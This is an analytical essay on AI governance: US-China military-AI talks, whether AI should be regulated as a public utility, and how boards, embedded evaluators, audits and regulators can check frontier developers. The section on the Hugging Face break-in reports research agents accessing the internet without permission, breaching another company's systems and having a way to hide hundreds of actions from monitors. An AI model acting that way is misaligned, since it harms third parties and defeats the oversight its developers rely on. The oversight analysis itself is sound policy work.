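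Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi and President Biden had made a similar but narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. No written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The report also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would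 check compliance, which would be hard because a weapon that waits for a human's approval can look exactly like one that does not.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details. The US and Chinese governments scheduled the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi would meet again within days. The two countries' armed forces were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow.

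The United States and China can each withhold something the other needs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China can restrict exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had threatened countermeasures. So far both countries have mostly used their restrictions to compete, but either could offer to relax them in return for inspections or limits on dangerous AI systems.

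## Should AI be regulated as a public utility? The debate since 2022

Most proposals would regulate AI companies like railroads or electricity companies, stopping short of the public ownership that Congress chose for atomic energy. The law professor Tejas Narechania made an early case for such regulation in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, published in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

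### The case for utility regulation

Narechania argued that one developer might serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Training a model takes a huge amount of computing, but answering one more question takes very little, so the average cost of an answer falls as more people use the model. He also argued that the developer of the first popular product has an advantage in data, because it collects users' questions and reactions before any rival can. It can use them to train a better model, which attracts still more users.

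Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, quote both arguments to reject them. They also point out that Narechania conceded that writing software costs little compared with building a power station and a grid, so competition between software companies wastes less money.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) extended the argument to the four layers of the AI industry: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer uses the one before it. ChatGPT, for example, used the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Many companies sold applications, but a few dominated chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud. A company that works at several layers can favour its own products, copy its customers' ideas or make it hard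 for them to leave.

Narechania and Sitaraman proposed using older utility tools for these problems, including structural separation, nondiscrimination rules and price regulation. They wanted rules in place before companies did harm, rather than relying on antitrust cases afterwards. They rejected the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the layers stay the same even as the models change quickly. They also argued that waiting would give the companies time to become powerful enough to block regulation.

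Sitaraman's research group, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has since worked out some of these proposals. Its *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a paper on "AI neutrality", which concerns start-ups that depend on other companies' models, and another that calls for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. The coding assistant Windsurf shows why a start-up might want a neutrality rule. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company.

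By October 2026 Sitaraman's argument relied less on natural monopoly. He lists several other conditions that can weaken competition, such as high switching costs or a need for rival companies to connect to each other. Utilities also tend to provide services that other businesses need and cannot resell, which gives the provider power over those businesses. AI fits this description only partly, because many start-ups resell access to models.

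### The case against

Goldstein and Salib point out that the papers of 2022 and 2024 came before two important changes. One was the arrival of cheap models nearly as good as the best. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure covered only the final training run, not the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure could leave out research too, and that anyone can now copy what DeepSeek learned.

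They expect imitation to stay cheap. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. Extra computing also brings diminishing gains. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a language model's prediction error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing used to train it. By that estimate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would have an error only about 12 per cent higher, because 10^0.05 is about 1.12.

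A small difference in quality can matter a great deal on long tasks, however. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time and the follower's 98 per cent. If the job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, the leader's model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the follower's 13 per cent. Customers with valuable work of this kind may pay a high price for the leader's model even when the follower's is free.

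Training has also changed. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Goldstein and Salib conclude that good practice problems now matter much more than user data, but they go too far in calling user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". In September 2025, the developer of the coding tool Cursor described retraining its autocomplete model several times a day using data on which suggestions users accepted. User data can also help a company keep its customers without improving the model, since an agent that knows someone's habits is hard to replace, as von Thun argued.

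Goldstein and Salib also think some market power is useful. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2025. Companies have little reason to pay for research if they expect rivals to copy it at once, or if they have no rivals. A lead of a few months might give developers a reward for their research and a reason to hurry. Goldstein and Salib would therefore leave the market for models alone for now. They consider price and quality regulation the worst option because officials would have to judge which lines of research deserve support, and even experts disagree about that.

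Their argument depends on the lead lasting long enough for the developer to recover the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. To recover that money during a six-month lead, the developer must earn about $167 million a month above its running costs, or $500 million a month if the lead lasts only two months. Fast imitation lowers prices for customers, but it could leave the most advanced research to companies with other large sources of income, such as Google.

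### What a second developer costs

The two sides also disagree about how large the fixed costs are. Goldstein and Salib compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion a year for answering users' questions. On those figures, one company would spend $6 billion to serve everyone. Two companies, each with its own model and half the customers, would spend $7 billion between them. That is 17 per cent more, compared with 67 per cent more in the earlier example of a town's water supply.

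But a developer must keep training new models. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that the leading companies put all their profits into research, along with hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $13 billion a year. If that is the fixed cost, one company would spend $18 billion and two would spend $31 billion, or 72 per cent more.

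By this measure, AI looks as much like a natural monopoly as water does. But unlike a second set of water pipes, which would only duplicate the first, a second AI laboratory may discover something the first one missed. This is a good reason to keep several developers even if one would be cheaper.

### Competition in models, chips and cloud

The lead in AI has changed often. On METR's time-horizon measure, as first published, Anthropic took the lead in February 2025, OpenAI in April, xAI in July, OpenAI again in August and Anthropic again in November. No company held it for four months, and Cotra found the leaders still close together in June 2026.

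Open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed models. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. Goldstein and Salib give a figure of six months. Epoch AI's estimates rest on benchmarks, which may overstate the abilities of models tuned to do well on them, and neither estimate covers the models of 2026. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that open models can only partly replace other competition. Users of open models still need chips and cloud computing, and a company that gives its models away can stop doing so.

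The markets for chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated than the market for AI models. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Goldstein and Salib accept that these markets are more concentrated, but take no position on whether this will last. They note that Google has begun to challenge Nvidia with its own chips. A strict ban on owning businesses at several layers might have prevented this competition.

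### Five criteria, layer by layer

McNish proposes a stricter test than Sitaraman's. He would regulate something as a natural monopoly only if it meets all five of these criteria:

1. Its economies of scale never run out, or it becomes more valuable as more people use it and customers cannot easily combine it with a rival.
2. Competing versions would be much the same.
3. The owner can separate it from the rest of the business without losing much.
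4. It has looked like a natural monopoly for a long time.
5. Regulating it would serve a compelling social purpose, which for McNish almost never means lower prices alone.

McNish applied the test to search and social media. For AI, the answers are roughly these:

| | Scale or network effects | Similar products | Separable | Long dominance | Social purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip-making | Strong, but one factory is not enough | Partly | Yes, TSMC already works for others | Yes | Yes, national security |
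| Cloud computing | Partly, since customers can use several | Yes for raw computing, less for other services | Probably | By three companies together | Yes |
| Frontier models | Disputed | No, each is better at some tasks | Partly | No | Yes |
| Applications | Usually weak | No | Rarely | No | Seldom |
| Web index | Strong | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Frontier models most clearly fail the test's requirement of long-standing dominance, and McNish would wait before regulating anything that might soon face competition. Chip-making comes closer to passing, but TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan, where an American commission could not set its prices.

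The web index, a searchable copy of the internet's pages, may be the best candidate for public utility regulation, although it is older than chatbots. AI products need one to look up recent facts. According to McNish, Google's index covers about 45 billion pages and Microsoft's Bing index about 7 billion. Bing's reportedly cost $4.5 billion. A newcomer would struggle to build another because many large websites block unfamiliar programs that try to copy their pages. The order in the American search case may not help AI companies much, given the proposed limits on grounding, the use of search results to inform AI answers.

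McNish also warns that a simple nondiscrimination rule applies only to what a company has already opened to others. An AI developer could avoid such a rule if it stopped selling access to its best model and used the model only in its own products.

### A rate case for an AI model

Full utility regulation would require a rate case, in which a commission sets the company's allowed revenue. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion training a model and $3 billion a year running it. It expects to sell 1,000 trillion tokens a year, at a steady rate, tokens being the fragments of text by which developers usually charge. The commission allows a return of 10 per cent a year, and there are no taxes.

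The training cost is the obvious rate base, but the commission must decide over how many months to depreciate it:

| Depreciation period | Price per million tokens in the first six months | Training cost still to recover after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $5.46 | None |
| 12 months | $4.29 | $600 million |
| 24 months | $3.71 | $900 million |

With a 12-month depreciation period, the developer's total for the first six months consists of $1.5 billion in running costs, $600 million in depreciation and a $45 million return on an average rate base of $900 million. Dividing that total by 500 trillion tokens gives $4.29 per million tokens.

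If a rival releases a better model after six months, many customers will leave and the developer may never recover the rest of its training cost. The commission could add the loss to the price of the developer's next model, but a rival with no such loss to recover could then undercut it. Recovering the training cost over six months avoids the loss, but makes early customers pay nearly 50% more than they would with a 24-month period.

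The old argument over how to value the rate base would return too. If training costs halve every eight months, a model that cost $1.2 billion to train could be matched for $600 million after eight months and $150 million after two years. An AI developer would therefore want the commission to value its model at original cost, rather than at the current replacement cost that utilities favored in the 1920s.

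The commission would also have to decide whether customers should pay for failed experiments. Rent for computing is an operating cost and would earn no return, so OpenAI or Anthropic could raise its profit by buying data centres even where renting was cheaper. Averch and Johnson described this incentive to overbuild.

Electricity has a natural unit, but a token is a poor measure of what a customer gets. One model may need 5 million tokens for a job at $2 per million, and another may need 1 million at $5. The second costs more per token but does the job for half the price. If regulators capped the price per token, a developer could collect more by making its model wordier. Charging per completed task would avoid this, but someone would have to judge whether the model had completed each task.

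Prices also change quickly. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. They say the fall took about eight months, but OpenAI released o3 in April, so it took less than four. The price of output tokens fell less, from $40 to $10. British Telecom's first price cap required cuts of 3 per cent a year after inflation. A regulator setting a cap for OpenAI could hardly have predicted that it should require cuts of more than 70 per cent in four months.

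Illinois law gives the state's commission up to 11 months to decide a rate case, and many other states take about as long. That is nearly three times the longest period any company held the lead on METR's measure in 2025. A commission can reduce the delay by letting a new price take effect at once and ordering refunds later, as federal regulators do for wholesale electricity. But a refund would come too late for a start-up that had already closed because it could not afford the price.

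Cloud computing would be easier to regulate this way. The large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, and an hour of a particular chip is a reasonably clear unit to price. Even there, a rule against cloud companies favouring their own AI products would probably do more good than a regulated price, and the regulator would need much less information.

### Dangerous models and political influence

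Utility law developed mainly to deal with price and access. Julie Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, argues that it pays too little attention to how a company designs its system and where it gets its inputs. A commission can make an electricity company serve everyone at a fair price even if the company burns coal, and governments had to pass separate environmental laws to limit the pollution. Utility regulation could similarly widen access to AI without changing how it is built. Developers train models partly on data from online platforms that were designed to track people and influence their behaviour. Cohen thinks this contributes to models presenting fiction as fact and sometimes producing antisocial content. Wider access to such models would expose more people to these faults.

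She may blame data too much. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that models invent facts partly because the usual tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. But this too is a fault in how developers build models, and a commission concerned with prices and access would have no reason to look for it.

A duty to serve could increase the danger if it forced a developer to supply people who wanted help with hacking. The law can allow exceptions, as it let innkeepers refuse a guest for a good reason, but someone must decide whether a refusal protects the public or merely hurts a competitor. Regulators had the same difficulty when AT&T objected to other companies' telephones. More competition does not solve the problem either, since it would only make the same dangerous capability cheaper. An entry licence could require safety tests, but a commission used to reviewing accounts would need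 different staff to judge the results.

Lawmakers have also tried to limit utilities' political influence. The holding company act of 1935 barred the large utility groups from making political contributions. But regulated companies have a great deal to gain from politicians. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, secretly paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. The speaker then helped to pass a law in 2019 that made customers pay more than $1 billion to rescue two nuclear plants. McNish doubts that utilities have more political influence than other large companies. He may be right, but the Ohio case shows that a regulated company can still do political harm.

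AI companies could also influence politics through what their models tell people. McNish proposes competition as the answer for search engines, because users could compare results and leave a biased search engine. This would work for chatbots as long as people used more than one, or heard from others who did.

### Europe's platform rules and an American charter

The European Union already applies several tools of utility regulation to large technology companies without setting most of their prices. Under its Digital Markets Act, Google must share search data with some AI services, and large search engines may not rank their own services above rivals'. The biggest messaging services must also connect with smaller ones that ask. The messaging requirement took effect in March 2024, but WhatsApp did not announce its first two connections, both with little-known apps, until November 2025. The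 legal right to connect was not enough to create strong competitors quickly.

The Act can cover search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but AI models are not on its list. Since September 2025, a separate law, the Data Act, has required cloud companies to help customers move to a rival, and from January 2027 it is due to ban switching charges. The Data Act's approach is promising because it applies to cloud computing, a concentrated layer of the industry, and does not require a regulator to work out a rate base.

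Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US Congress from Seattle, proposed a more ambitious framework in November 2026. It would require AI companies to obtain federal licences and reserve board seats for unions and the public interest (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). It would also require safety testing (Saxena, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 2026).

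The split would affect Google most, because it owns chips, a cloud service and one of the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken investment from their cloud suppliers, so Congress would have to decide how large a stake counts as ownership. The railroads' separation rule left that question open. Officials could also withhold Jayapal's charter from a company that broke its terms.

### Public options

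A public option is a government service that people can use instead of a private one. Harvard's Ash Center recommends publicly owned computing, data and models, partly so that governments depend less on companies whose interests may conflict with theirs. India has started with computing. The chairman of its telecoms regulator said in January 2026 that the government was providing affordable access to more than 38,000 AI chips and had a secure cluster of 3,000 more for strategic use (Business Standard, *AI infra must be resilient, self-regulated to manage risks*, 2026). This could help many researchers and start-ups, but it is far fewer than the roughly 200,000 chips xAI had at a single site in Memphis in 2025.

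Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government could do much to increase competition at the frontier. Private investors are already spending enormous sums, and a public laboratory would have to bid against them for engineers and chips. They would support one that pursued a goal the market neglects. One example is Apertus, an open model that Swiss public universities released in September 2025. It was never likely to beat the leading models, but its developers documented the training data and respected websites' requests to leave their content out. A public model can address Cohen's concern about data more directly than a rule about access can.

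A public service can also help regulators by showing what something costs to provide. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt defended the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, as a "yardstick" for judging private companies' prices. The companies complained that the comparison was unfair, because the Authority borrowed more cheaply and paid less tax. Regulators could use a public cloud to judge private cloud companies' prices if they adjusted for such advantages.

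The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator suggests that if the boom in AI investment ends in a crash, the government could build a public cloud cheaply by taking over data centres that no longer have enough customers. Otherwise, it would have to build its own or rent from the companies that dominate the market. The accelerator's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* warns that some public programmes are more likely than others to entrench monopolies. Giving researchers vouchers for Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud would widen access, but it would also send public money to companies whose power the programme was meant to reduce.

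## Who can stop an AI developer? Boards, auditors, regulators and owners since 2023

At a frontier AI developer, most of the people who can halt a dangerous experiment work for the company. The company also writes its own safety policy, carries it out and decides whether it has complied. Rules on price and access would not let anyone halt such an experiment.

Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023. It promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting a group of trustees, and in February 2026 the company dropped the promise. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic would now consider a delay mainly when it had a clear lead over its rivals. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Since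 April 2025, OpenAI's policy has similarly allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

Anthropic has a point that a pause by one company may achieve little when its rivals are only months away. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it withdrew the pledge just as its models were becoming capable enough for the pledge to matter. A company's promise to itself is weak, like the "parchment barriers" Madison criticised, because nobody else is well placed to enforce it.

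### Boards and trustees

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that sold its products. The directors owed investors no duty to make money. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

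OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman, but the company could not run without its staff and Microsoft's computers, which the board did not control. The board also knew little about the business. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors might have done better if they had explained themselves, since employees knew Altman but had no details of the charge against him. In 2024 a law firm that reviewed the firing found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

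In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, obtained conditions, including that a safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board, but most of the Foundation's other directors are, so they largely supervise themselves.

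Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and select their own successors. They appointed the technology executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025, but they have not publicly opposed the company's management. A large enough majority of shareholders can rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, so the trustees might lose their power if they blocked something that most investors wanted.

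Boards matter less at the other three large developers, where founders control the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta but owns only roughly 13 per cent of the shares. Google's two founders hold just over half the votes at its parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. Directors at these companies can argue or resign, but they cannot remove a founder who wants to stay.

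### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran without many of the safeguards on its public products. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission, but the leaders who later dealt with the problem did not grasp its extent |
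| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation run on |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation, and it resumed testing after repairs |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and widened their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack by an AI agent |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the test |
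| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI found that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena |
| September | California opened a formal investigation |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. It contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face also tried to use leading AI models to study the records of the attack, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. An investigator who can use only the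 developers' products may therefore be unable to examine what those products have done.

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test in June and chose not to. The company says that its current monitoring system, had it been running on the test, would have called in the security team more than a day before the break-in. It has also since changed its rules so that staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because employees no longer have to be certain of danger before interrupting expensive work, but OpenAI's own staff still apply the rule.

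OpenAI also decided on every pause in its training. After the break-in it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. After another research model got limited access to the internet in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that training resumed on 1 October and that the company announced this on 23 October, so outsiders could not question the decision before it took effect. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

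The pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, so they were more than symbolic. But they came after a public embarrassment, so they do not show how the company would respond to a danger that only its own staff had seen.

Public authorities mostly sought information. Alabama's subpoena came about six weeks after the break-in. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general was leading a group from 15 states that sought information, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September. California served its subpoena at about the same time. The state is also asking about other security incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).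 These inquiries may lead to penalties, and that prospect could make developers more careful, but none of the inquiries stopped a training run.

OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the break-in. Many checks on developers, including the power of Kolter's committee to block a release, apply when a company releases a model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues that outsiders who examined only finished models could not have caught the problem.

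### Investigators whom the company invites

After the break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which had first offered them two. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. Their remit covered the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies.

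An evaluator can have a reason to be gentle with a company even when the company doesn't pay it. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It has other funding, including commitments of around $71 million raised in six months, but it still needs companies to give it access. METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgements while drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions.

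A separate pilot review ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal code. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the public got a broad summary in October and that the evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

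In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with about the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would match this, but the terms each company then agreed to were quite different.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews what Anthropic says about biological and chemical weapons, needs the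 company's approval to publish.

The right to redact still matters a great deal, as Anthropic's heavy cuts to METR's report on its pace of improvement showed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo, will send six people for four months and publish two reports. According to Apollo's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), so an employee who knows of a problem may never meet the assessors.

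METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than METR had proposed. A third assessor, Transluce, can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves. The fourth, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct their models, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

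Mowshowitz is right that these terms give the assessors less access than employees have. He also gives OpenAI credit for choosing capable assessors when no law required it to have any. The assessors may well find things that the company missed, as the pilot review did. The arrangement is least reliable when OpenAI already knows about a problem and would rather not publish it.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who owns it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and lists Hugging Face among the organisations Anthropic is talking to. But Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face and has also agreed to invest in Anthropic, so Hugging Face might soon belong to an Anthropic shareholder.

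Anthropic compares METR's role to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR and the bank inspectors have similar access but very different powers. The table compares METR with national bank examiners and some other checkers.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | What can follow a bad finding |
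|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders | Anthropic, by ending the arrangement | METR publishes it, and Anthropic decides what to do |
| Auditor of a listed American company | A committee of the company's board | The company | The same committee | The financial regulator can reject the accounts |
| Examiner of a national bank | A federal agency | The banks, through compulsory fees | The agency | Orders, fines or the removal of managers |
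| California's attorney general | Voters | Taxpayers | Voters | A lawsuit and fines |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | EU budget | The European Parliament | Fines, or limits on selling the model |

National banks pay for their own examiners, so industry funding does not by itself make oversight ineffective. It matters more that a bank cannot choose a friendlier examiner or dismiss one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if developers can give the findings little weight in their decisions. METR could warn that a training run was dangerous but could not stop the run.

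### Audits and the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised outside checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their executives and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that the one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider audits the company, and its board reviews the results, so three of the four layers are inside the company.

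The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord may even have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in about 120 days. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI developers, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose department buys from them. Trump wants the force to keep America ahead in AI, and its report will also cover the risks. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it had been combining similar roles, promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety.

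Illinois has put auditing into law, which is stronger than a pledge because the company can no longer decide to go without an audit. An audit's quality depends on the auditor's independence, and the history of financial audits is a useful guide. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect auditors.

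A financial auditor can test a company's accounts against detailed rules developed over decades. AI has few comparable standards, so an AI auditor may end up checking whether a developer followed its own policy. A company with a weak policy could then pass easily.

### What public authorities can order

California's main law on frontier developers, which dates from September 2025, requires the largest ones to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI spent that much on research and development about every 40 minutes in the first half of 2025, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

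By the start of October 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more bills to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Other new California laws protect children who use companion chatbots or toys that contain chatbots. Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, so California may have to defend its rules in court.

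The European Commission has the broadest powers of any authority discussed here. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in.

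Europe's market is large enough that developers would have reason to take the threat seriously. But losing a model would also hurt European businesses that rely on it, and the Commission would have to be willing to accept some of that harm. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a developer puts a model on the market, so the Commission may have little say over an internal experiment like the one in July, even though it can recall a product.

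### Competing private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, proposed in 2025 that governments authorise private organisations to certify developers. A developer could choose which organisation to join, or join none. A developer that met the organisation's standards would be protected from some lawsuits over what customers did with its models. Ball expected private bodies to hire better experts and revise their rules faster than a government agency would.

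The danger is that developers will choose the least strict regulator, as American banks have done. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

Ball answers that the government would supervise the private bodies and could withdraw their authority. Whether that would work depends on how likely the government is to discover leniency, as an example with invented numbers shows. A private regulator has five clients, each of which pays it $2 million a year. If it refuses to certify one of them, that client leaves and the regulator keeps $8 million. If it certifies the client anyway, it keeps all $10 million unless the government finds out and shuts it down. Leniency is therefore worth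 $9 million on average if the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, which is more than the regulator would earn by being strict, but only $7 million if the chance is 30 per cent.

The government would still need enough expertise to catch bad certificates fairly often. That is less work than regulating every developer directly, so the proposal could make sense for a government that cannot hire many specialists.

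Some critics think large developers want regulation because it will keep out smaller rivals. Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for a licensing system for the most powerful models, and in 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The worry has a sound basis, because a rule that costs $20 million a year to obey takes 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but 40 per cent if it is $50 million.

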